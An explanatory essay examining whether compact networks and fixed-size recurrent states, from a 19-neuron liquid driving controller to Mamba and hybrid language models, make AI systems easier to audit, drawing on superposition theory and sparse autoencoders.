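# Do small size and compressed recurrent state make large models easier to audit?

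## The claim and what an auditor has to inspect

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does its task well, and they then stay fixed while it runs. Because programmers don't choose the parameters one by one, they can't explain from the code alone why a network rejected a loan application or turned a steering wheel to the left. An audit is an examination, by someone other than the model itself, of what a model does, why it does it and what it did in a given run.

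According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), auditors of large language models usually submit inputs and examine the outputs without inspecting the model's internals, a method known as black-box auditing. White-box access also lets them inspect the parameters, the activations (the values the network computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (which measure how much an output would change if an internal value changed slightly). In a model with billions of parameters, that is a lot to inspect, with no obvious place to start.

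Some developers blame the design of large language models for making them hard to audit. Most are transformers, which keep a record of every word they have processed. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size working memory and updates it with each word. Recurrent networks can also be very small, and people who build small ones have long argued that outsiders can inspect them more easily.

Ramin Hasani, who developed compact recurrent "liquid" networks at MIT, said in *“Liquid” machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (Ackerman, 2021) that his design is "more interpretable" because a few expressive neurons are easier to look into than many simple ones. He made a stronger claim in a TU Wien Informatics press release about a driving network with 19 neurons, saying that his team could identify each cell's role in each decision, which he called impossible in larger models. His MIT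 colleague Daniela Rus made the same argument from neuron counts in VentureBeat's *How MIT's liquid neural networks can solve AI problems*. The conventional alternative in that article needs about 100,000 neurons.

Hasani, Rus and two colleagues then founded Liquid AI and extended the claim from steering cars to general-purpose AI. The company's December 2023 launch announcement, *A New Generation of AI Models from First Principles*, credits its framework with "causality, interpretability, and efficiency". In a TechCrunch interview that MIT News summarised, Hasani linked "explainable" models to the accountability and safety of large AI systems. A later company post, *Introducing Liquid Labs*, lists "transparent and analyzable behavior" among the traits of Liquid AI's foundation models. Neither company post gives a measurement.

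These statements are loose, so it is fairer to test the best version of them. Take a model with few parameters that keeps everything it remembers in one block of numbers, never enlarges that block, and changes it only by a short published equation. An auditor could go through all the parameters, copy the block at any moment and follow every change to it. That argument has four parts:

1. Fewer parameters mean less to examine.
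2. A fixed-size state is a bounded object, which a long conversation does not enlarge.
3. One snapshot, a copy of the state at a single moment, holds all the memory that matters.
4. The equations that update the state are legible.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Have you heard about MIT's liquid neural networks?* raised early doubts about the point on parameters. One objected that a few neurons doing a complex job need not be easier to understand. Another added that a network with fewer neurons per concept needs more superposition, which means storing several features as overlapping directions in the same numbers.

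Liu and Yang (2026) tested the effect of size in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. In most of the networks they planted a known relationship, such as risk climbing once a laboratory value passed a threshold, and they asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to find it. When Astra had only the printed weights and no tools, it did worse on larger networks. It succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it found the threshold in all three runs, but found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three. With a calculator, size no longer mattered. Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks up to the largest, and did as well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions.

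A low parameter count helps an examiner who reads raw numbers, but the benefit was already shrinking at a few thousand weights, and language models commonly have billions. The success of the black-box runs probably does not extend to language models either, because these networks had at most twenty inputs, which a short script can sweep, while nobody can test all possible texts. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* reports that language models making simulated court, credit, admissions and medical decisions showed substantial bias in many cases where black-box tests showed little.

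### How a transformer processes a sentence

The other three parts of the claim concern memory, and judging them requires knowing what happens inside a model as it processes text. A language model takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) prompt a model with an unfinished sentence about the American state that is home to the Space Needle. The sentence ends with "shares its northern border with", and the model has to supply the country. To answer "Canada", the model has to go through an intermediate concept that the prompt never mentions, which Wang and Reid identify as Seattle. An auditor would like to find that concept inside the model.

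A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is the token's residual stream. At the start, the vector for the last word, "with", contains no information about the Space Needle.

An attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's vector. The layer takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Its output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the key for "Needle" closely matches the query at "with", the value for "Needle"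 dominates the sum and enters the residual stream of "with".

Later tokens need the same keys and values, so the model stores them in the key-value cache. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) gives the cache's size as 2LHdn numbers, for L layers, H attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel within a layer), d numbers per key or value, and n tokens. Each token keeps its own keys and values, and because only n changes during a run, the cache grows by the same amount with every token.

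### How a recurrent model processes the same sentence

A recurrent language model also has layers and a residual stream, but no such cache. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, see the difference as one of compression: attention does not compress the text at all, while a recurrent model is only as good as the compression in its state. Their model, Mamba, is the best-known state-space model, a type of recurrent network in which each layer carries a state s from token to token by two short equations:

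s_t = A_t s_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t

The subscript t is the token's position in the text. The input x_t is what reaches the recurrence at that token, after some processing of the residual stream. The old state, s_(t-1), is all that remains of the earlier tokens. A_t sets how much of each old entry is kept, and B_t sets where in the state the new input goes and how strongly. The product B_t x_t is the token's write. C_t determines what the layer reads from the updated state, and the result, y_t, goes on towards the residual stream. Wang and Reid's version adds a term to the readout, D_t x_t, which lets an input reach the output without passing through the state.

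For example, if the state is a single number that starts at zero, A is always 0.5, and B and C are always 1, then the inputs 4, 0 and 2 produce the states 4, 2 and 3. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 would also produce a final state of 3.

In earlier state-space models, A, B and C were the same at every token. In Mamba, Gu and Dao made the update depend on the input, so that a layer can keep a name and let filler words fade. Mamba's A is still a fixed parameter, but the layer combines it with an input-dependent step size, Δ_t, and multiplies the old state by exp(Δ_t A). The parameters therefore contain only the rule for computing A_t, B_t and C_t, and an auditor has to run the model on a text to get their values.

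This is very legible in one respect, because once these values are known, the update is linear and anyone can unroll it back to the first token. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) does this and gives an exact formula for the influence of token j on the recurrence's output at token i, which is C_i, times the product of all the A's from j+1 to i, times B_j. Attention assigns the same kind of weight, so an auditor can draw up a matrix of which token influences which, as for a transformer. But Mamba produces far more of these matrices. It runs a separate recurrence for every channel (one entry of the layer's input vector), and a channel with N state entries yields N matrices. By the paper's estimate, a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many as an attention layer. The formula also does not cover the gates, convolutions and dozens of further layers that surround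 each recurrence. An auditor can check every step of the arithmetic without learning what the steps do for the model.

### A small model and a small state are different things

Parameter count and memory size vary independently. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) count any model that generates text with constant memory as recurrent. They worked with RWKV-v5, a recurrent model with 7 billion parameters and a fixed state, and BTLM-3b-8k, a transformer with 3 billion parameters and a growing cache. They expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, and their argument did not depend on parameter counts. Evidence that small networks are easy to inspect is therefore not evidence about fixed states, and vice versa.

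The recurrent state also has many separate parts. The Mamba-2 model that Wang and Reid examined has 2.7 billion parameters and 64 blocks, each with its own state. According to Paulo and colleagues, a Mamba layer also moves information between tokens through a short convolution, so a complete copy of the layer's memory has to include the last few inputs to that convolution.

With those additions, the point about snapshots is reasonable for a purely recurrent model. *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a Goomba Lab post by one of Mamba's developers, explains that such a model can access its context only through its state. Anything that has dropped out of the state can no longer affect the output.

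Many current models, however, are hybrids that mix attention layers with recurrent or convolution layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which Wang and Reid used as a control, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Liquid AI now builds its models mostly from short gated convolutions, with roughly 30% attention layers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*. In a hybrid with full attention, the recurrent state stays the same size while a separate key-value cache grows, and a snapshot of the state doesn't include the cache. Wang and Reid call their joint readout of Nemotron incomplete for this reason.

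### Five tasks for an auditor

Seven cases, from the 19-neuron driving network to the hybrid language models of 2026, put the claim to the test. The word "interpretable" is too vague to judge them by, because it covers at least five different jobs:

- Read what the model represents. At the word "with", does anything in the residual stream or the state stand for Seattle?
- Explain how the model computed an output. Which layers and which earlier tokens led from the Space Needle to Canada?
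- Confirm the explanation by intervention, that is, change an internal value and observe whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.
- Reconstruct what happened earlier in a run. Which instruction did the model receive 5,000 tokens ago, and what did it do with it at the time?
- Monitor a running system, with automatic checks on its text or internal activity.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also treats describing components, validating methods and monitoring models in real time as separate problems. Wang and Reid likewise separate finding a concept in a model's state from showing that the model uses it. In one of their tests, the model has to infer an unstated country to name a language. Finding "Brazil" in the state does not show that the answer depends on it. If the answer does depend on Brazil, replacing it with Mexico inside the model should change the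 answer to Spanish.

An architecture may make one of these tasks easier and another harder. A fixed-size state seems to make monitoring easier, since checking it takes the same amount of computation at the hundred-thousandth token as at the hundredth. But it seems to make reconstruction harder because, as *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) points out, fixed-size states do not preserve past tokens as separate items that one can look up.

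Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found a sharp division between the two memories in two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They gave each model a context, then erased one of the memories before asking a question. With only the key-value cache left, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items, but followed an earlier instruction about the answer's language only about 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state left, retrieval accuracy fell to zero, but the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy at following the language instruction. Because models never run with a memory erased in normal use, the team also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the cache and the language came from the state.

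With only the cache left, the models could correctly name French as the requested language but still answered in English. An auditor who found "French" in the cache and looked no further would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The zero for retrieval from the state measures only what the model itself can retrieve from that memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open how much a separately trained probe could extract from it.

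## The 19-neuron driving network from which the claim came

The best-known evidence for the claim is a steering controller. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to keep a car in its lane using only 19 control neurons. These neurons receive 32 numbers extracted from a camera image, and 253 synapses, or weighted links, carry the signals between them. The team calls the design a neural circuit policy, where "policy" is the usual robotics term for a rule that turns observations into actions. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), presents an earlier version of the study, including much of the method.

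The network's task is narrow. It receives 30 images a second and outputs one number for each, the curvature of the path the car should follow. A short formula converts the curvature into a steering-wheel angle. In the road tests, the car drove at a constant 4.47 metres per second on a private track, so the network did not have to control speed or choose a route.

### From a worm's reflex to a steering controller

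The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists know the function of many of its neural circuits. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) copied one of these circuits, which makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. They kept its wiring and used a random search to adjust the other parameters until the circuit could park a small rover. In this paper they already claimed "interpretable dynamics at the cell-level".

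The driving network keeps only the general layout of the worm's nervous system. Its 32 inputs go to sensory neurons, which feed 12 interneurons. The interneurons feed six command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron that produces the steering output. The figure of 19 leaves out the sensory neurons. Signals travel forwards only, except among the command neurons, which also connect to one another. An algorithm draws the individual synapses at random within this plan and uses a coin toss to set whether each one excites or inhibits its target.

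The four-layer layout may still help the network imitate human drivers. In Hasani's offline test against recorded human driving, the average squared error was 3.22 with this layout, 5.19 with fully random wiring and 5.18 with all neurons connected. But the errors varied so much between test rounds that the advantage is uncertain.

The change in inputs matters more to an auditor. The parking circuit had four inputs: a start signal, two position coordinates and the rover's heading. Anyone inspecting it knew what each sensory neuron stood for. The driving network's 32 inputs are unlabeled features that it learned from images.

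### The liquid time-constant neuron

The control neurons are of a type that Hasani and Lechner call liquid time-constant neurons. The state of neuron i is a single number, x_i, which changes continuously:

C_i dx_i/dt = g_i (L_i − x_i) + Σ_j w_ij σ(γ_ij (x_j − μ_ij)) (E_ij − x_i)

The sum runs over the neurons j that feed neuron i. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the synapse from j opens as x_j passes the threshold μ_ij, and γ_ij sets how abruptly it opens. An open synapse pulls x_i towards the value E_ij with a strength of up to w_ij. When all synapses are closed, x_i drifts back to its resting value L_i at a rate that depends on the leak g_i. A larger C_i makes x_i change more slowly.

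Collecting the terms that contain x_i gives the neuron's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds:

τ_i = C_i / (g_i + Σ_j w_ij σ(γ_ij (x_j − μ_ij)))

The incoming signals appear in the denominator, so the time constant changes with the input, which is why it is called "liquid". For example, a neuron with C and g equal to 1, a resting value of 0, and one synapse with w = 3 and E = 1 settles at 0 with a time constant of 1 when the synapse is closed. When the synapse is fully open, the neuron settles at 0.75 with a time constant of 0.25, so the input changes both the neuron's final value and how fast it gets there.

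Hasani and colleagues argued in 2018 that such quantities make a network easier to interpret because they come from the biophysics of real nerve cells. An auditor can learn from them what each parameter does to a neuron, but knowing that a synapse opens at a threshold of 0.3 isn't enough to work out what on the road pushes the signal past 0.3.

The controller carries only 19 numbers from one camera image to the next, so its memory is a very small fixed-size recurrent state. In one respect, that memory is harder to trace than Mamba's, which an auditor can unroll exactly. In the driving network, earlier states pass through σ and help set the later coefficients, so the influence of an earlier image does not reduce to a simple product.

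The memory is also short by design. Hasani argues that a driver following a lane does not need images from more than a few seconds ago, and that longer memory could make a controller learn spurious connections. He trained the recurrent networks on sequences of 16 images, about half a second of driving. Such a network offers little evidence about auditing a state that has to preserve an instruction over thousands of tokens.

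### How small the whole system is

The 32 features come from a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across an image to detect edges and larger shapes. Hasani gave the same convolutional design to two conventional recurrent controllers with 64 neurons each: an LSTM, which uses gates to decide what to remember, and a CT-RNN, whose neurons also change continuously. He also tested a much larger convolutional network with no recurrent part. His thesis gives these sizes:

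| Controller | Parameters in the convolutional network | Recurrent neurons | Synapses | Parameters in the recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |
| Convolutional network only | 5,068,900 | none | none | none |

The small controller has just over 1% of its system's parameters. The complete system is 63 times smaller than the large convolutional network, but only 23% smaller than the system with the LSTM. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020), a news report on the published paper, says the control network is 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN, but the synapse counts in the thesis give ratios of about 97 and 24.

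The reduction in size did not make the network less accurate. On recorded driving around Boston, the neural circuit policy had an average squared error of 3.22, close to the 64-neuron LSTM's 3.17 and below the large convolutional network's 4.28. Hasani reports that when the team added random noise to the camera images on the private track, the small controller left the road less often than the others. This is good evidence that lane keeping needs few control neurons, and an outsider could have established it without looking inside the network.

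### What the team saw inside

Some of the evidence for interpretability comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a camera frame that contributed most to the network's output. Hasani computed them by averaging the activity in each convolutional layer, then starting with the deepest layer's average and repeatedly enlarging it and multiplying it by the average from the layer before, working back towards the size of the image. The neural circuit policy's maps were brightest around the horizon. The LSTM's maps mostly highlighted the roadsides and shifted with the lighting. The large convolutional network's maps highlighted the roadsides but not the road itself.

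These maps are useful to an auditor because they might expose an alarming reliance on parked cars or billboards. But the calculation uses only the convolutional layers and none of the 19 neurons. The controller may have affected the maps indirectly, since the team trained both parts together and identical convolutional designs produced different maps with different controllers. Even so, the maps describe the part of the system that is larger and harder to interpret. They show where in the image there was activity, but they don't identify any of the 32 features.

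Hasani then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of neurons that accounted for as much of their joint variation as possible in each network. In the neural circuit policy, this combination accounted for 92% of the variation and separated bends from straight road. It accounted for 83% in the large convolutional network, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM.

Small size can't fully explain that result, because the largest of the four networks came second. The task also makes a single dominant pattern likely, because all the neurons contribute to one steering output, and how far to turn is most of what changes from moment to moment on a winding road.

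Hasani based the claim about individual cells on plots of the test track, coloured by each neuron's state and time constant at each point. He described five neurons in detail. One interneuron became active and reacted faster in left turns, while another became active in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, and another handled small corrections on the straights. The motor neuron reacted more slowly in bends. Hasani also plotted the remaining neurons and wrote that the same immediate interpretation extends to every cell.

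His press-release claim about every cell's role in each decision is stronger still, and the plots support only a more modest version. They link each neuron's activity to a stretch of road, which helps with the first of the five audit tasks, reading what a model represents. They also help somewhat to explain an output, because an auditor can follow the 253 synapses from an active interneuron to the motor neuron. Small size is an advantage here, because a person can look at every neuron in the controller in one sitting, which nobody can do with the activity of a large language model.

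The thesis uses "interpretable" and "auditable" interchangeably and defines them very broadly, to include causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. By that definition, a controller becomes more auditable if it stays on the road despite noise, even if nobody can explain any of its decisions.

### Testing the claim about every cell

If the car swerves left when the shadow of a tree falls across the road, an auditor might open the controller and find that the left-turn interneuron was active. That only partly explains the swerve. The auditor still has to work out, from the 79,420 parameters of the convolutional network, why a shadow produced the same 32 features as a bend. Alexander Amini, another member of the team, says in MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* that this network "has nothing to do with the actual steering". The two parts are less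 separate than that suggests, because the network reduces each image from 46,800 numbers to 32, and training shaped that summary to reduce steering errors. Much of the decision about what counts as a bend may already be made before any of the 19 neurons becomes active.

The evidence for the cell roles also comes from limited conditions. Every lap followed the same outer path, counterclockwise, at the same speed, and the training data for these runs came from the same track. A neuron that looks like a left-turn detector might partly be responding to the trees or the light at particular bends, and plots from a single track can't rule that out.

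A label chosen after looking at the activity is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. If an interneuron causes left turns, holding it at its straight-road value should make the car understeer in left bends and leave right bends mostly unaffected. Hasani's map, pattern and cell analyses do not include this test, because he measured activity without changing any neuron's state. He does use this kind of intervention in the next chapter of the thesis, where he examines LSTMs partly by ablation, which means disabling cells and measuring the loss of accuracy.

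The controller is small enough to test neuron by neuron, an advantage its developers could have used more. An auditor could disable each of the 19 neurons in turn, then each of the 171 pairs, and compare the resulting steering with written predictions. In a simulator, an auditor might even be able to try all 524,287 combinations. These experiments could test the neurons' plausible roles, but they would not explain the convolutional network.

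Of the two remaining audit tasks, the driving study offers some help with monitoring, because 19 numbers take little computation to record and check while the car is moving. It offers almost no help with reconstructing the past. The team obtained its traces of neural activity after the drives by running the recorded camera images through the networks again. A copy of the final 19 numbers would not have been enough to reconstruct those traces.

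### An attempt to measure interpretability

Three years later, members of the same group, including Hasani and Rus, tried to score interpretability instead of relying on visual impressions. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared small controllers on three tasks: balancing a simulated pendulum, making a simulated two-legged robot run, and driving in a simulator built from real road data. Disentanglement here means that separate neurons correspond to separate behaviours.

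Wang and colleagues ran a trained controller and recorded each neuron's activity together with the state of the world, such as the angle and speed of the pendulum. For each neuron, they then fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that predicts the neuron's activity from that state. One path through the tree might be "less than 0.2 metres from the lane centre, and pointing within 0.1 radians of straight ahead". They treated every path as a behaviour. They also trained a classifier to infer the path from the neuron's activity, because a robot in use may not have access to the true state of the world.

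Their most informative score is the mutual information gap. For each behaviour, it finds the neuron whose activity reveals most about it and measures that neuron's lead over the runner-up. A large gap means that an auditor knows which neuron to watch. They also counted the paths in each neuron's tree, on the reasoning that people find shorter explanations easier to use. The main results were:

| Architecture | Gap, pendulum | Gap, running | Gap, driving | Paths per neuron, pendulum | Paths per neuron, running | Paths per neuron, driving |
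|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 5.00 | 5.66 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 4.75 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 4.90 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 4.70 | 5.94 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 3.45 | 3.94 | 4.12 |

The neural circuit policy had the largest gap on every task, and its gap in driving was twice the next largest. It also needed the fewest paths on two tasks, but in driving the GRU, a gated recurrent network simpler than the LSTM, needed fewer. Its other scores were less favourable, and in driving the LSTM did better on modularity, which measures whether each neuron specialises in one behaviour.

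Wang and colleagues gave all six architectures comparable numbers of neurons, so these results don't show that smaller networks are easier to interpret, and any difference has to come from the design. A continuous-time update is apparently not enough, since the CfC, also a continuous-time design from Hasani's group, had one of the lowest gaps in driving. The layered, sparse wiring of the neural circuit policy is a more likely cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the team examined only the command neurons in the neural circuit policy but the whole recurrent state in the other recurrent networks.

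The decision trees also have limits. People choose the variables that the trees may use, and the driving analysis focused on two, the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. If a neuron responded to shadows, the method would have to describe it in terms of lane position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen states may fail to capture what a controller has learned. They also point out that each tree uses the state at a single time step. The method therefore does not explain how a recurrent network uses its memory, which is the part of the claim that matters most for language models.

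Wang and colleagues compared the ranking by gap with the ranking by explanation size, and the two agreed moderately for the pendulum and better for driving. Both measures come from the same decision trees, so some agreement is unsurprising. The idea that shorter explanations help people comes from an earlier study by other researchers, which measured response times and satisfaction. A more convincing test would give auditors the trees for several architectures and see which of them can predict the robot's next mistake.

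The method may be most useful for monitoring. In the running robot, one command neuron peaked when a foot touched down too early and the robot was about to trip or flip over. Wang and colleagues suggest watching such neurons to detect failures. An automatic check would need only a neuron whose activity reliably signals an impending failure, not a complete explanation of the controller.

### From controllers to a language-model company

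The claim broadened as the researchers moved to new applications. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* (Tylkin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the design from cars to aircraft. Hasani also began to link interpretability with causality, saying in remarks carried by OpenGov Asia that because these systems reason causally, "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions". That doesn't follow, because a controller could respond to the true causes of a good steering decision, such as the course of the road, through internal steps that nobody understands.

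Liquid AI's four founders, Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus, were all authors of the driving paper. In its 2023 launch announcement, Liquid AI extended the claim to general-purpose models and quoted an investor, Stephen Pagliuca, as saying that the technology "allows for explainability as opposed to the black box of existing models". General-purpose models are a different kind of product from the controllers in the published evidence, which had a handful of neurons and one or a few outputs. Liquid AI's current language models consist mainly of gated convolutions and attention layers.

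On its current "About" page, Liquid AI now calls itself an "efficiency-first foundation model company" and promotes models that are cheap to run, specialised, private and able to work on many devices. It still describes its mission as building trustworthy AI. Its values for staff include documenting their decisions and preferring mechanisms "whose behavior can be inspected" to black-box shortcuts. These are sensible rules for engineers, but the page gives no interpretability scores for the company's language models.

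## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A controller can keep a car in its lane with 19 neurons because the task requires few distinctions. A language model has to distinguish many more things, including languages, names and programming commands. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples.

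Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a smaller network doesn't simply give an auditor a shorter list of features to read. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced this problem in networks simple enough to understand completely. They attribute it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their explanation gives a reason to think that shrinking a network can make its contents harder to read.

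### A toy network with too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to store. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S (the sparsity). Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to restore the original:

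h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction in h that stands for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, or how much an error in it costs.

In one experiment, the network was given five features but only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

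An even smaller case shows why this helps. Suppose two features share a single number, h, with W = [1, −1] and no offsets. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0, then h is 0.8, the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into the correct answer of zero. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.6, then h is only 0.2 and the network gets both features wrong. But at 90% sparsity, both features are present in only 1% of inputs, whereas if h stored only one feature, the network would lose the other in 10% of inputs.

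ReLU is essential to this arrangement. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

Representing more features shrinks the left-hand sum, but overlap between their directions raises the right-hand sum. A linear network never benefits from representing extra features with overlapping directions. A ReLU network can, because ReLU removes negative interference and, with a negative offset, small positive interference as well. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features share one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as the features become sparser, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

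The pentagon also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. If one of its corners lies along the first axis, the first number in h responds to all five features and the second responds to four. An auditor who studied only the first number would find a mixture of unrelated inputs, even though each feature has a definite direction. But polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular directions has the same effect on each neuron.

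### The argument applies to transformers and recurrent networks

Features overlap in the toy network, which has no attention or recurrence, because there are more useful features than dimensions. Overlap helps a network only if most features are absent most of the time and a nonlinear step follows the readout. Language meets the first condition, since a feature such as one for dogs is irrelevant to most words, and both transformers and recurrent language models contain nonlinear layers. Both also pass a residual stream of fixed width from layer to layer, so neither design avoids the problem. A recurrent state may add to it, because many tokens share the same block of numbers.

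Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their findings generalise to real networks. The best evidence of overlap in large models comes from their output layers, which assign a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of transformers and found that the tokens' directions overlap. A recurrent model with the same vocabulary and width would also have fewer dimensions than tokens.

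Width doesn't limit a layer to a small total number of features, either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them linearly. Accuracy falls when many features are active at once.

### How interference depends on width

A simple calculation shows how width affects interference between features. Suppose each feature's direction is a random unit vector in d dimensions. An auditor or a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. A fully present feature contributes 1 to its own readout. Each other active feature adds interference that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has variance 1/d. If k features are active, the variances add up to about k/d, so the total interference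 has a standard deviation of about √(k/d).

With 50 active features, the typical interference is about 0.11 in a model 4,096 dimensions wide and 0.22 in a model 1,024 dimensions wide. This twofold difference has a much larger effect on false alarms. If an auditor counts a feature as present whenever its readout exceeds 0.5, and the interference follows a bell curve, an absent feature causes a false alarm about three times in a million in the wider model and about 1.2% of the time in the narrower one. An auditor who checks 100,000 absent features at one token would usually get no false alarms from the wider model and nearly 1,200 from the narrower one.

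Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive a more general formula, in which the variance is the number of active features, times the average squared strength of a feature, times the average squared overlap between directions. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the overlap term approaches 1/d, as in the simple calculation. Their simulated features have strengths between 0 and 2, which would raise the two figures to about 0.13 and 0.26.

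Real models seem to follow the 1/d rule, at least in their output layers. In models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. They didn't measure overlap between concepts in the middle layers, where an auditor would look for something like the unstated "Seattle" in the Space Needle sentence.

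If two models are equally capable, the narrower one may therefore have more overlap to untangle. That conclusion depends on a calculation that uses random directions, but training can find better ones. In the toy networks, each feature often ended up interfering with only a few others. The calculation also treats every active feature as equally strong. Most importantly, it assumes that both models have the same number of features active at a time. To bring its interference down to 0.11, the narrower model would need to have only 12 or 13 active features instead of 50.

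### A small model may represent fewer features

A small model may store fewer features, leaving less for an auditor to find. Guo and colleagues tested this possibility in a toy network with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. When the network was narrow, it represented some features with a clear direction and the rest with almost none. As they widened it, more features gained a direction, until the network represented all of them.

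Their theory predicts that this threshold width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the number of active features and n is the total number. With 50 active features, the expression is about 265 for 10,000 total features and about 610 for ten million. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on how much the features vary in strength, and the threshold rises when some features are much rarer than others. Still, it suggests that a layer with 1,024 dimensions might represent every feature and tolerate the extra interference.

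At every width Guo and colleagues tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, so features overlapped even when the network left some out. The number of features per dimension was highest near the threshold, so a network well below it had fewer per dimension than one of middling width. When features differed in frequency, the narrow networks tended to omit the rare ones.

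The counter-argument is therefore strongest for specialised systems. A driving controller can ignore nearly everything except the road and still do its job. The argument is weaker for compact general-purpose models, which developers promote as matching larger ones, because a model that leaves out many useful features will perform worse. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition in training so that smaller models can match larger ones. If that works, small models would become more capable by packing features more densely, which would leave auditors with more overlap to deal with.

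### How sparse autoencoders try to undo the overlap

Researchers can try to reverse the compression. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes an activation vector x from the model and re-expresses it as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

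The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training penalises the difference between x and x̂ and the amount of activity in z. The columns of W_dec are learned directions that together form a dictionary. The autoencoder might describe a vector of thousands of numbers using a few dozen active items from a dictionary of 65,000. Researchers then label an item by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with the help of a language model. The method needs only an internal vector or matrix to reconstruct, so it also works on recurrent models. One team has trained such a dictionary on the state of Qwen3.5.

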